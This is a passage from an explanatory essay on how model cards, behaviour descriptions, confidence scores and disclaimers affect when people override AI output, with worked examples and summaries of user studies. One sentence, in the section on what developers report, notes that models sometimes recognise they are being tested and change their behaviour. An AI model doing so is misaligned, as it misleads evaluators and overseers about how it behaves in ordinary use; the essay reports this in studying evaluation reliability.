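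Crisan and colleagues designed an interactive card that let readers type in their own sentences, upload their own data and see results for subgroups they chose. Analysts could use it to test the model on the cases they deal with, but a quick trial can mislead them. A model that is right only 55% of the time will get all five of five test sentences right about one time in 20.

These interviews show what people ask for, and only experiments can show whether it would improve their decisions.

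### Turning an average into advice on one decision

A made-up example shows how a developer could meet some of these needs. Suppose a tool looks for fractures in wrist X-rays, and its model card reports an accuracy of 92.5% on 2,000 test images. A doctor suspects a fracture in a child's wrist, but the tool reports none. From the card, the doctor might conclude that the tool has a 7.5% chance of being wrong, regardless of the patient's age or whether the tool reports a fracture. Breaking down the same test results by age and by what the tool reported gives very different figures.

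| Patient and output | Number of outputs | Wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, "no fracture" | 1,160 | 20 | 1.7% |
| Adult, "fracture" | 440 | 60 | 13.6% |
| Child, "no fracture" | 310 | 40 | 12.9% |
| Child, "fracture" | 90 | 30 | 33.3% |

The developer could replace the accuracy figure with this entry:

> We tested the tool on 1,600 adults and 400 children. A quarter of each group had a fracture. When the tool reported no fracture, it was wrong for about 1 adult in 58 and 1 child in 8. When it reported a fracture, it was wrong for about 1 adult in 7 and 1 child in 3. We recommend getting a second opinion if you suspect a fracture in a child and the tool doesn't report one.

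A behaviour description is a plain statement of how accurate an AI is on a named type of case. This one also lets the doctor take her own suspicion into account. Suppose she spots 85% of fractures and wrongly suspects one in 10% of unbroken wrists, so she is 8.5 times as likely to suspect a fracture when there is one. If her errors are independent of the tool's, then by Bayes' rule her suspicion multiplies the odds of a missed fracture by 8.5. The odds rise from 40:270 to 340:270 for the child, or a 56% chance of a fracture, and from 20:1,140 to 170:1,140 for an adult, or a 13% chance.

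So when the doctor suspects a fracture and the tool doesn't, she is probably right if the patient is a child and probably wrong if the patient is an adult. She might still order another scan for the adult to be safe. These estimates assume that her errors and the tool's are independent, but in practice they won't be fully independent, as with the radiologists and their AI. The developer could avoid that assumption by reporting how often the tool was right when it disagreed with doctors in the past.

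Breaking down the results makes them less certain because each group is smaller. With only 310 "no fracture" outputs for children, the true error rate could plausibly be from 9% to 17%. For the 90 "fracture" outputs, it could be from about 24% to 43%. Mitchell and colleagues recommend reporting such ranges, which would help readers avoid treating "1 child in 3" as exact.

The figures also depend on where doctors use the tool. If only 5% of the children at a clinic have fractures, instead of 25%, the share of the tool's "fracture" outputs that are wrong rises from 33% to 76%, even if it recognises broken and unbroken wrists as well as before. The share of its "no fracture" outputs that are wrong falls from 13% to about 2%. This is one reason Sendak and colleagues want each hospital to have its own label, with results from its own patients.

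A general chatbot is harder to describe like this because no developer can foresee every type of question. But an employer whose staff use a chatbot for the same few tasks every week could test it on those tasks and write a short entry for each.

### What developers choose to report

Breaking down results helps only if the developer publishes the bad ones. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged that a model card is only as reliable as the people who write it, and they doubted that standards would soon be strict enough to prevent misleading cards. They also recommended other checks, such as outside audits.

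A developer can mislead readers by publishing only its best test results, even if those results are accurately reported. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time on each of ten types of case, and the developer tests it on 200 cases of each type. The best of the ten results will typically be about 84%, just by luck. If the developer publishes only that result, readers will think the model is more accurate than it is.

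Choosing what to test has a similar effect, even when developers have good reasons. Campsie and colleagues found that AI companies often run different tests, and that even on the same benchmark, they may use different tools, settings or subsets of the questions. New tests can be useful because leading models now score near the maximum on several older ones. But a user deciding which of two models to believe about a particular kind of question may find no result that covers both.

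Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and change their behaviour. Campsie and colleagues note that Anthropic has reported this in its own tests and acknowledged that it makes the results a less certain guide to how a model behaves in ordinary use.

### When the model changes

Even a complete and honest document becomes misleading if it isn't updated when the model changes. Mitchell and colleagues give an example in their card for a tool that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", while version 5 treated different groups more equally. A moderator with the original card had good reason to distrust version 1's scores for such comments, but if she applied the same advice to version 5, she could override many correct scores.

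Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, tested what happens when a model changes after people have learned its weaknesses. They hired online workers to play a game in which an AI called Marvin labelled 150 objects as defective or not. Players could not judge the objects themselves. For each one, they could accept Marvin's label, earning 4 cents if it was right and losing 16 if it was wrong, or get a guaranteed correct answer with no gain or loss.

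Marvin was right 80% of the time at first, and its mistakes followed a pattern that players could learn, such as always being wrong about blue squares. Halfway through, the researchers raised its accuracy to 85% for some players. Updates that only removed old errors improved results. Other updates also introduced errors on objects that Marvin had previously got right, and players who received them did worse than players whose Marvin stayed at 80%, because they had to learn a new pattern.

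The payments show how much an outdated belief can cost. Suppose a player has learned to reject Marvin's labels only for blue squares, which make up 20 of every 100 objects, and doesn't notice the update.

| Marvin's errors per 100 objects | Correct labels rejected | Wrong labels accepted | Earnings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the update: all 20 blue squares | 0 | 0 | $3.20 |
| After: 15 of the 20 blue squares | 5 | 0 | $3.20 |
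| After: 15 other objects and no blue squares | 20 | 15 | $0.20 |

In the last row, an extreme case, every old error is fixed and every remaining error is new. A player who knew the new pattern would earn $3.40. One who follows the old pattern rejects correct labels and accepts wrong ones, even though Marvin has become more accurate. In the game, a needless rejection cost the player only the 4 cents, because the alternative was always correct. When the alternative is the person's own judgement, some needless rejections become spurious overrides.

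Bansal and colleagues also measured how often updates introduce new errors. Their compatibility score is the share of cases the old model got right that the new model also gets right. They trained pairs of models to predict reoffending, deaths in hospital and unpaid loans, using 200 examples for the old model and 5,000 for the new one. The new models performed better overall, but their compatibility scores ranged from 40% to 76%. Few companies start with a model trained on so little data, so most commercial updates probably change the model less than these did.

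Developers can reduce the problem by training the new model to avoid errors on cases the old model got right. Training normally minimises a measure of error, *L*. Bansal and colleagues instead minimise *L* + *λD*, where *D* is the new model's error on those cases and *λ* sets how heavily to penalise it. In their tests, a moderate penalty made updates more compatible without much loss of performance, but a heavy one could make the new model noticeably worse.

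New models now come out quickly. Google DeepMind released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November 2026, its fourth model in seven weeks, according to the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Few users will have switched four times, because a company's new models don't all replace the same product. But even one switch can make what a user has learned about the old model out of date, and a hospital that has tested the old model on its own patients would have to test the new one too.

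Developers often publish a new document with each major model. Anthropic issued system cards for Claude Fable 5 in June, Claude Opus 5 in July and Claude Fable 5.1 in September. Two days after publishing the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5, Anthropic corrected figures that carried the wrong model's name and a passage that gave the wrong setting for the model's best result on one test. Such corrections help only readers who look at the document again.

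A long new document also doesn't necessarily show users which old habits to change. To do that, developers would need to list the types of case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. An overall compatibility score is not enough, as another example from Bansal and colleagues shows. A doctor has learned to trust a 95% accurate model on elderly patients, and the developer replaces it with a 98% accurate one that makes its mistakes on those patients. If 100 of 1,000 patients were elderly and all 20 of the new model's errors were on them, the compatibility score would still be about 98%, but the model would be wrong about one elderly patient in five.

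## Does describing an AI's strengths and limits change what people override?

In the thousand-case example, the AI was right on 900 cases and the person, working alone, on 700. Suppose the AI's errors are concentrated in one known type of case, such as scans of children, where it is right on only 40 of 100. It is right on 860 of the other 900. The person is still right 70% of the time in both groups, and within each group her errors are independent of the AI's. If she reads about the AI's weakness in a behaviour description, she can use her own judgement on those 100 cases and follow the AI on the rest, which gives 70 + 860 = 930 correct decisions.

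| What the person does when she and the AI disagree | Spurious overrides | Warranted overrides | Correct out of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follows the AI | 0 | 0 | 900 |
| Overrides half at random | 135 | 35 | 800 |
| Always overrides on the weak type, half at random elsewhere | 141 | 56 | 815 |
| Always overrides on the weak type, never elsewhere | 12 | 42 | 930 |

She makes 12 spurious overrides, compared with 135 for someone who overrides half of all disagreements at random. She also makes 130 more correct decisions, 15 from overriding more on the weak type and 115 from overriding less everywhere else. Someone who treats the description only as a warning, and goes on overriding at random elsewhere, gains only the 15, for a total of 815 correct decisions. The AI is right in 12 of the 54 disagreements on the weak type, but in 258 of the other 286, or 90%. Before she read the description,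 her best estimate of the chance that the AI was right in any disagreement was 79%, so she now has more reason to follow it on the other types of case.

The gain is easily lost if cases of the weak type are hard to tell from ordinary ones. For every 100 ordinary cases she decides herself because they resemble the weak type, she gets about 26 fewer right than if she had followed the AI. After about 117 such cases, she would have done better to follow the AI every time. She also has to be better than the AI on the weak type. If those cases are as hard for people as for the AI, and she gets only 40 of them right, she does no better than someone who always follows the AI.

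### Descriptions shown beside the case

*Misplaced Trust* (2020) noted that no study had yet conclusively established whether the kind of information in a model card helps users, or which users it helps. Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) tested this fairly directly in *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*. They recruited 225 online workers for three tasks: telling genuine hotel reviews from fake, sorting satellite images into ten kinds of landscape, and identifying ten species of bird. Each task had three groups of 25. One group worked alone, another saw an AI's answer for every item, and the third saw the AI's answers plus, on some items, descriptions of its behaviour.

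The researchers scripted the AI's answers to control its errors. Each person labelled 30 items. The AI was right on 19 of the 20 ordinary items. The other ten were five each of two types that such models tend to get wrong. The AI was right on two of the five items of the first type and one of the five of the second. In the review task, the two types were reviews of fewer than 50 words and reviews with more than three exclamation marks. In the image tasks, they were pairs that look alike, such as clouds and glaciers or two species of woodpecker. The third group saw a sentence beside each of these ten items, such as "the model is 20% accurate for this type of instance".

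| Task | All 30 items | 20 ordinary items | 10 items of the weak types |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hotel reviews | AI with descriptions beat no AI by about 14 points | Both AI groups beat no AI | No significant differences |
| Satellite images | No significant differences | Both AI groups beat no AI | No significant differences |
| Birds | AI with descriptions beat no AI by about 8 points | Both AI groups beat no AI | On woodpeckers, the group with the AI alone did worse than both other groups |

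People who had the AI and the descriptions were not significantly more accurate overall than people who had the AI alone in any of the three tasks. The only significant overall differences were between people who had both and people who had neither. Average accuracy on reviews and birds was higher with the descriptions than with the AI alone, and with about 25 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a gain of several points, but it doesn't establish that adding descriptions improves overall accuracy.

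The woodpecker results are the clearest evidence that a description can change how people respond to an AI's weak spot. People could tell the two species apart reasonably well by themselves, did worse when they saw an AI that was usually wrong about them, and relied on it less and recovered when they also saw the description. The ordinary items matter more for spurious overrides, because the AI was right on 19 of the 20 and almost anyone who overrode it on those items made a mistake.

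Cabrera and colleagues credit part of the overall gain to these items. They suggest that once people can attribute the AI's errors to a few well-defined types, it seems more reliable on everything else, and they follow it more. This effect produced 115 of the 130 extra correct decisions in the example. Judging by the middle of the reported ranges, people with the AI alone did about 13 points better on ordinary reviews than people without it, and people who also had descriptions did about 20 points better. A seven-point difference between the two AI groups would be useful, but the paper doesn't report it as significant, and it says the difference for birds was not significant. The explanation is plausible and fits these numbers, but it needs testing in a larger study.

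On the weak types of review, the descriptions made no detectable difference. Cabrera and colleagues think people knew that the AI was probably wrong but not whether to override it, which is understandable because people working alone got only 56% of reviews right. But the task had two possible answers, so where the AI was right 20% of the time, the opposite answer was right 80% of the time. Someone who reversed the AI's answer on all ten weak reviews and followed it on the others would have got 26 of 30 right, or 87%. Always following the AI would have given 73%, and all three groups averaged less than that. Advising people to choose the opposite answer on weak reviews might have worked better than giving them the accuracy figure.

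People had little room to improve on the satellite images. They were about 90% accurate without help, and they caught the AI's errors on the types of image it handled poorly whether or not they saw a description.

Some features of the experiment probably made the descriptions more effective than they would be in practice. A third of all items belonged to a weak type, and seven of the AI's eight errors were on those items, a clearer pattern than in most real models. Participants also didn't have to remember or recognise the weak types, because the relevant description appeared next to each item it applied to. Someone who read a model card last month has to do both. However, the researchers had told both AI groups that the AI was 90% accurate, although it was right on only 73% of the items they saw. People who noticed may have doubted the other figures too, which would have made the descriptions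 less effective.

An exploratory analysis suggests that people needed time to make use of the descriptions in at least one task. In the review task, the two AI groups began at about the same accuracy, and the group with descriptions improved by roughly 0.6 percentage points per item. In the bird task, the group with descriptions was ahead from the start.

Participants who saw the descriptions and those who didn't gave the AI similar ratings for trustworthiness and helpfulness, and were about equally willing to use it again.

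### Finding the weak types

Someone has to find the types of case where a model is weak before anyone can describe them. In *Beyond Predictions*, Behzad, Gurney and colleagues (2025) tried to automate this search. Their main model predicted with 80% accuracy whether people in California earned more than $80,000 a year. They then trained a simpler model, a decision tree, to predict where the main model would be wrong. The tree sorted people into groups using a series of simple questions about them. For each group, the researchers could calculate how often the main model was right.

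In the experiment, 272 people did the same income-prediction task. Some worked alone. Others saw the main model's prediction by itself, with its overall accuracy, with its confidence, or with its accuracy for similar individuals. Any information about performance improved results. Accuracy for similar individuals also helped people judge when to trust a prediction, perhaps slightly more than the model's confidence did.

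The decision tree could tell the main model's errors from its successes only 66% of the time. Behzad and colleagues allowed for this when they chose the 40 cases. The main model was wrong on eight, and for four of those the figure for similar individuals was misleadingly high. A description compiled from past errors will have gaps of this kind. In the thousand-case example, too, 40 of the AI's 100 errors lie outside the weak type, so a person who follows the description perfectly accepts all 40.

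Each group had only about 50 people, and everyone learned the right answer after every decision. Some may have worked out the model's weaknesses for themselves, so the study can't show how the figures would help someone who gets no feedback.

### A single accuracy figure

Developers more often publish one accuracy figure for the whole model. *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models* (Yin, Vaughan and Wallach, 2019) tested whether such a figure changes how often people follow a model, and whether it still does so once they have seen the model make predictions. Participants read about real speed dates and predicted whether one person would want to see the other again. They then saw a model's prediction and could switch to it.

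The first experiment had 1,994 participants. The researchers told some of them that the model was 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% accurate on earlier data, and gave the rest no figure. Everyone saw the same predictions for the same 40 dates. At first, people who had read 90% or 95% switched to the model's answer more often than the others. After 20 dates, all participants learned their own score so far and the model's, which was always 80%. The stated figure mattered much less after this feedback, explaining 1.4% of the variation in switching, down from 6.1% before.

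Only 68 of the 1,994 participants did at least as well as the model on the first 20 dates. The others would have scored higher by switching every time they disagreed with it, so showing a high accuracy figure moved nearly everyone in the right direction. But the switching rate includes switches to the model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones, so the experiment doesn't show whether people got better at choosing when to rely on the model.

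After the feedback, people in all ten groups agreed with the model more often, including those who had read that it was 95% accurate and then found that it scored only 80%. Yin and colleagues concluded that people were probably comparing the model's score with their own. For example, some participants had read that the model was 60% accurate and then scored above 60% but below 80% themselves. Their switching rate rose by 15 percentage points in the group on flat pay and by 11 points in the group that earned a bonus for each correct prediction. Like Ben, who overrated himself, they could not have learned their own score from a document about the model.

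Two further experiments varied the model's record. In the second, with 757 people, the model got either 55% or 100% of the first 20 dates right. People who had read that the model was 90% accurate still followed it more than those who had read 60% if its record was perfect, but there was no detectable difference if its record was poor. In the third, with 1,042 people, the stated accuracy was either 50% or 90%, and both this figure and the model's record affected how often people followed it. Yin and colleagues suspect that the stated accuracy mattered again after a poor record because the gap between 50% and 90% was wider.

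It makes sense for users to give their own experience a lot of weight when a developer's test cases may differ from their own cases. But early experience is noisy. A model that is right 90% of the time has about a 1 in 12 chance of getting at least two of its first five cases wrong. Yin and colleagues recommend telling people how uncertain such a short record is, so that a few early errors don't lead them to distrust an accurate model.

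Stating an AI's accuracy can also make people trust it when they shouldn't. *On Human Predictions with Explanations and Predictions of Machine Learning Models* (2018), which studied fake hotel reviews, found that people trusted the machine's predictions more when given any statement of its accuracy than when given none. This held even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance in a task with two possible answers. Restating the 50% as a number of correct predictions out of a total almost removed the effect, possibly because people could then see how poor the accuracy was.

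He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023), in *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*, used familiar analogies to explain an AI's accuracy figure. The analogies could make the figure easier to understand, but people who understood it better did not necessarily rely on the AI more appropriately or perform better with it.

### Disclosing a limitation to people judging skin lesions

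A statement of limits may also fail to identify any cases that people should treat differently. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, tested a disclosure of this kind with 418 people in the UK. Each participant looked at 15 images of skin lesions, each shown with an AI's score for the likelihood of melanoma, a reliability score, and a map of the parts of the image that most influenced the AI. Participants rated their trust in each prediction and how trustworthy it seemed, and estimated its accuracy, all on scales from 0 to 100.

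The researchers randomly assigned people to one of five versions of the onboarding. The limitation in the last version was that rotating, blurring or brightening an image slightly could greatly change the AI's output, even though the lesion was the same.

| Onboarding | Average trust in the predictions, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No examples | 67 |
| Two examples of confident predictions | 70 |
| Two examples of unconfident predictions | 71 |
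| One example of each | 71 |
| One example of each, plus the limitation | 73 |

People who read about the limitation trusted the predictions more than people who saw no examples, and estimated the AI's accuracy about six points higher. These were the only consistent effects of the onboarding, and they appeared only in the case-by-case ratings. The groups did not differ significantly on a general trust questionnaire at the end, once the researchers accounted for people's general tendency to trust AI and a few other characteristics.

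Dzindolet and colleagues also found that telling students why an automated aid might err raised their trust in it. But the difference between the first and last groups may not come from disclosing the limitation, because the last group also saw two examples that the first group didn't. The group that saw one example of each kind is a cleaner comparison, and its difference from the last group, about two points, could easily be chance.

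Ventura and colleagues also measured how well calibrated each person's trust was, using the distance between their ratings and six measures of the AI's actual performance. Each participant saw one of five sets of images, and the AI did better on some sets than on others. The set a person saw explained about 31% of the variation in calibration, while the onboarding explained about 3%. The researchers conclude that the examples people see while using the AI matter more than what they read beforehand.

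Part of that gap is arithmetic, because the AI's actual performance differed between the sets of images. Even if everyone gave every prediction a 70, the distance between their ratings and that performance would depend on which set they saw. In the trust ratings themselves, the set of images explained 6.4% of the variation and the onboarding another 5.4%, so by that measure both had similarly small effects.

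Calibration didn't improve over the 15 cases, but this is less discouraging given that participants never learned whether a prediction was right. They also never had to accept or reject a prediction, so the study couldn't measure overrides. The limitation gave them little to act on, because someone looking at a photograph of a mole can't tell whether a different camera angle would have changed the AI's answer.

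### "AI can make mistakes"

The vaguest description of an AI's limits is a standing warning that the AI may be wrong. In the thousand-case example, such a warning would lower accuracy if it only made people override more often at random. It can help only if it prompts people to check the answers and they can tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Bo, Wan and Anderson (2024), in *To Rely or Not to Rely?*, tested the effect of adding a reminder to AI advice. 400 people answered two hard logical reasoning questions from the LSAT, the US law school admission test, and estimated the number of chickpeas or jellybeans in two jars. They answered each question alone, saw advice from GPT-4o, and answered again. For one group of about 100 people, the advice ended with a reminder to "verify this information and adapt it to your specific problem". Another group saw the same advice without the reminder.

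The researchers selected the advice so that good and bad advice were about equally common. For the jars, they counted advice as helpful if following it would have improved the person's estimate. Since people could move partway towards the advice, the researchers used three definitions of following it.

| Task, and what counts as following | Helpful advice not followed, without and with the disclaimer | Unhelpful advice followed, without and with the disclaimer |
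|---|---|---|
| LSAT, switching to the advised answer | 34%, 29% | 56%, 44% |
| Jars, any move towards the advice | 9%, 9% | 85%, 78% |
| Jars, more than halfway | 20%, 26% | 61%, 53% |
| Jars, almost all the way | 53%, 61% | 32%, 21% |

On the LSAT questions, the disclaimer appears to have made people less likely both to override correct advice and to follow wrong advice. The ratio of following correct advice to following wrong advice rose from 1.17 to 1.62, a statistically significant increase. The drop in overrides of correct advice was not significant by itself. Each group had only about 60 cases in which the person's first answer was wrong and the advice was right, so a five-point change is about three answers. Final accuracy also did not differ significantly between the groups.

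On the jar task, people with the disclaimer gave the advice less weight overall but didn't become significantly better at telling good advice from bad. The share who rejected helpful advice rose by six to eight percentage points under the two stricter definitions, though these increases could be due to chance.

The tasks may differ because of how easily people can check the advice. Anyone can check an argument about a logic question by rereading the question, so a reminder to verify gives people something to do. With a photograph of a jar, people can recheck the arithmetic in the advice, but many of the beans are hidden, so they can only trust the number less. Bo and colleagues offer a related explanation, that the disclaimer added just enough friction on the LSAT questions to interrupt a habit of accepting the advice.

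Whether a general disclaimer is worth having also depends on how often the AI is right. The advice in Bo and colleagues' study was wrong about half the time, and extra caution does little harm at that error rate. Suppose the disclaimer affected the person in the thousand-case example as it did the jar estimates under the strictest definition, with a shift of eight points on helpful advice and 11 on unhelpful advice. She would reject about 22 more correct outputs and catch about eight more wrong ones. With the shift from the LSAT questions, she would reject about 14 fewer correct outputs and again catch about eight more wrong ones. This calculation is rough, but whether the same disclaimer helps or does harm could plausibly depend on the job.

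Two more recent studies measured how people feel about warnings but didn't count overrides. In an experiment with 500 people, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions reduced trust, especially when the risks concerned health. It didn't make people more confident about deciding when to rely on a model. Participants who knew less about AI tended to lose more trust without gaining any of this confidence. If lower trust leads to lower reliance, they would be the most likely to start rejecting good answers, but the study didn't test that.

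*The Transparency Trap* (2026) found that disclaimers on AI-generated information did not reduce trust much. One respondent became more confident because the disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limitations. Participants rated the influence of a banner at the top of the page at 3.11, against 3.12 when there was no disclaimer. The paper interprets this as a sign that people no longer notice such banners. But the rating probably doesn't measure influence well, since participants gave nearly the same score when there was no disclaimer to rate.

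The evidence doesn't establish that general warnings make people override correct output more often. People may ignore such warnings too often for them to have that effect, and Bo and colleagues expect the effect of a fixed disclaimer to fade as users get used to it. A warning that people heed is riskier when the AI is more accurate, unless they can check its answers.

### What patients want on a label

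One way to decide what to tell people about an AI is to ask what they want to know. *Key Information Influencing Patient Decision-Making About AI in Health Care* (2026) did this with 340 US adults who had recently seen a doctor. Participants imagined that their doctor had recommended a smartwatch app that detects atrial fibrillation, an irregular heart rhythm. In the first of two experiments, they compared 16 pairs of labels, and for each pair chose the device they would trust more and the one they would rather use. The figures below are the average change in the chance of choosing a device, in percentage points.

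| Difference in the label | Trust more | Rather use |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions regulatory approval | 19.3 | 13.3 |
| Reports high rather than low performance | 16.6 | 14.9 |
| Mentions oversight by a health professional | 15.5 | 17.9 |
| Describes the benefit over usual care | 14.1 | 15.6 |
| Data sharing is opt-in rather than opt-out | 9.0 | 10.9 |
| Mentions endorsement by experts | 7.3 | 9.0 |
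| Reports external rather than internal validation | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Safety checks are proactive rather than reactive | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Regulatory approval may be a good reason to buy the watch, but it is much less useful for deciding whether to believe one of its alerts. External validation means testing the device on patients from somewhere other than the source of its training data. It hardly affected people's choices, although it is one of the better guides to whether the performance figures will hold for a new patient. The study suggests that such procedural details may be too abstract for most patients, and recommends explaining what they mean for the patient's own care.

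Performance figures also had less effect on people who find health information hard to read. High rather than low performance made people with high health literacy 21 percentage points more likely to choose to use the device, but those with low health literacy only eight points more likely. In the second experiment, participants rated labels one at a time and agreed in 84% of ratings that the label was easy to understand, but nobody tested whether they had understood it.

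The second experiment came closer to measuring reliance by asking whether people would seek a second opinion. Participants were less likely to say they would when the label mentioned regulatory approval or professional oversight. In practice, that could mean fewer needless appointments after correct results or more missed errors. The study can't show which, because no participant wore the watch or received an alert.

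These preferences are still useful for persuading people to read a label. But a hospital that chose the label's contents by popularity would put regulatory approval at the top and might drop external validation. To find out which label keeps patients from dismissing correct alerts, the hospital would have to give different labels to different patients, show them both correct and false alerts, and record which ones they dismissed.

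## Should an AI show its confidence or reasons with each answer?

A behaviour description gives the same advice for every case of a given type. In the fracture example, the doctor can learn from it that the tool is wrong about one child in eight when it reports no fracture, but not whether the tool is wrong about the child in front of her. A confidence score or an explanation is specific to each case, so it could help her distinguish between two scans of the same type.

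### Stated and actual accuracy

A model's confidence is calibrated when its stated probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (Nizri, Azaria and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an overconfident weather model that puts the chance of rain at 90% on days when it rains only 70% of the time. The paper describes overconfidence as common in modern neural networks. An underconfident model is right more often than its stated probabilities imply. The table compares three invented AIs that answer yes/no questions.

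| Stated confidence | Calibrated AI, share right | Overconfident AI, share right | Underconfident AI, share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 60% | 50% | 80% |
| 80% | 80% | 60% | 92% |
| 90% | 90% | 70% | 98% |

Suppose a person is right 70% of the time and her errors are independent of the AI's. She follows the AI when its stated confidence is above 70% and otherwise keeps her own answer. With the underconfident AI, she keeps her own answer whenever it states 60% confidence, although it is right in 80% of those cases. In every 100 such cases, she overrides the AI on the 38 where they disagree, and the AI is right in 24 of those. An accurate confidence score would have prevented these 24 mistaken overrides.

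With the overconfident AI, she gives up her own answer on cases rated at 80%, where the AI is right only 60% of the time. They disagree on 46 of every 100 such cases, and she is right in 28 of those. Overconfidence can also lead people to wrongly override the AI later. In the betting game described earlier, five confident errors reduced people's bets for the rest of the game, long after the AI's scores had become informative again.

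To be useful, a confidence score must vary between cases as well as be calibrated. Suppose an AI is right on 800 of 1,000 cases and gives each answer a score of 80%. The score is calibrated, but it contains no more information than the overall accuracy figure on a model card. Now suppose the AI rates half the cases at 98% and half at 62%, and both scores are accurate. The AI is still right on 800 cases, but a person who is right 70% of the time can follow it on the first half and use her own judgement on the second, which gives 490 + 350 = 840 correct decisions.

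Even a calibrated and informative score is too high once a competent person disagrees. In the thousand-case example, a calibrated AI could report 90% confidence in every case, but it was right in only 79% of the cases where the person disagreed. The score doesn't take the person's own judgment into account, so she has to lower it herself.

This may partly explain why the quiz teams that used confidence scores to choose between conflicting answers were right only 52.3% of the time. Easy questions, where a high score is most trustworthy, had probably produced few conflicting answers. Scores helped more in the fact-checking experiment, where a display with three confidence levels worked about as well as exact probabilities.

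### Does calibration change what people do?

Nizri and colleagues compared calibrated and uncalibrated probabilities. They trained a neural network to forecast rain in Australia and another to predict whether borrowers would repay loans. They recruited 150 online workers for the rain task and 175 for the loan task, and showed each person 20 cases.

In the rain task, participants imagined planning an outdoor activity, saw the probability of rain, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to cancel. They then learned whether it had rained and rated their trust in the system. In the loan task, they read about a borrower and rated how likely they were to approve the loan, then saw the predicted chance of repayment and could change their rating. They earned up to 10 cents for a good decision and lost up to 10 cents for a bad one.

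Calibrating the probabilities made almost no difference to trust ratings. The correlation between each person's ratings and the probabilities rose slightly with calibration in the rain task and fell slightly in the loan task.

But the uncalibrated networks' stated accuracy was already fairly close to their actual accuracy. The average gap was about 9 percentage points for rain and 6 for loans, and calibration reduced both to under 1 point. Hardly anyone could notice a change of that size in 20 cases, so the results are weak evidence about a model that is 20 or 30 points overconfident.

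A different adjustment did change behaviour. According to prospect theory, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed in 1979, people treat high probabilities as lower than they are and low ones as higher. Nizri and colleagues used a standard formula for the probability that people perceive, *w*, when the stated probability is *p*:

*w* = *p*^γ / (*p*^γ + (1 − *p*)^γ)^(1/γ)

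γ sets how strong the distortion is, and at 1 there is none. The researchers used 0.71, at which a stated 90% feels like 79% and a stated 10% feels like 17%. They ran the formula approximately in reverse so that a forecast would feel as likely as it really was. For a 79% forecast to feel like 79%, the system has to show about 90%.

Participants' ratings followed these adjusted probabilities more closely than the calibrated ones in both tasks, but participants did not report higher trust. Some of the improvement may have come from the numbers being more extreme, since people can respond more consistently to 5% and 95% than to 40% and 60%. The study partly addressed this by showing another group similar numbers paired with random outcomes. That group's ratings followed the numbers less closely, but this may be because its members could see that the forecasts were useless.

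The adjustment works by making a calibrated model look overconfident. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which exaggerating an AI's confidence improved people's final accuracy. That makes sense if people give a good AI too little weight, as the radiologists did. For people who already accept too much of its output, the same exaggeration would make their decisions worse. Users who track outcomes might also notice that answers labeled "90%" are right only 79% of the time, and then discount every score.

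### Admitting ignorance

An AI can also express low confidence by declining to answer. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures how often models do this when they don't know a fact, using questions from fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of all questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined or answered only in part. The rate indicates how often a model guesses when it doesn't know, and it varies widely among leading models. For Google's Gemini 4 Argon, at high effort, it was 4%. For Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, at maximum effort, the results imply a rate of about 57%. That model answered 79% of the questions correctly and had an overall score of 67, which is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, so about 12% of its responses were wrong.

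Two models might each answer 60 of 100 questions correctly without guessing and differ only in how often they guess at the other 40.

| Guess rate | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of answers given that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 57% | 60 | 23 | 17 | 28% |
| 4% | 60 | 2 | 38 | 3% |

Users have fairly good reason to doubt an answer from the model with the 57% rate, but overriding an answer from the other model would nearly always be a mistake. Users of that other model have to find 38 answers elsewhere instead of 17, but they know which ones.

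Real models also differ in how many questions they can answer correctly, so a high guess rate doesn't by itself make a model's answers unreliable. Claude Fable 5.2 guesses often but has the best overall score on the test, because it can answer so many questions correctly that only about 13% of its answers are wrong. The share of a model's answers that are wrong is more useful than its guess rate to someone deciding whether to believe an answer.

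Guess rates can also change quickly. On an earlier version of the test, Google's Gemini 3 Pro guessed at 88% of the questions it failed to answer correctly, compared with 48% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, according to *Google's Gemini 3 Pro and Nano Banana Pro*. Artificial Analysis (2026) has since replaced some questions, so the old and new figures aren't strictly comparable, but the new questions probably don't explain most of the fall from 88% to 4%. A user who learned to doubt Gemini 3 Pro's confident answers, and still doubts confident answers from Google's models, is probably rejecting many correct ones.

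### Judging by the wording

Chatbots don't usually give a numerical confidence with their answers, so users have to judge reliability from the wording. Wording is a useful guide to some extent between people. Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm*, cite research by Graeber and colleagues, who found that human explanations contain clues to their reliability, such as hesitation and hedging. A language model can write just as fluently when it is wrong, so a reader who takes fluency as a sign of knowledge will overrate the answer.

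Hedges such as "probably" or "I'm not certain" could help readers spot wrong answers, but only if the model uses them more often when it is wrong. If every answer comes with a hedge, readers learn no more than they would from a standing disclaimer. Hedges are also vaguer than numbers, so readers may interpret them differently. Someone who is right 70% of the time would override the answer if they took "probably" to mean 55%, but accept it if they took it to mean 90%.

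Khanna and colleagues estimated how much medical students overrated a fluent AI by measuring how far they changed their minds after reading its advice. Students who saw explanations changed their minds as if the AI were 88% accurate when it was right and 79% accurate when it was wrong. Its actual accuracy was 73%. The explanations raised this implied accuracy by only about four points, so the students would probably have overrated the AI without them too.

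### Explanations beside right and wrong advice

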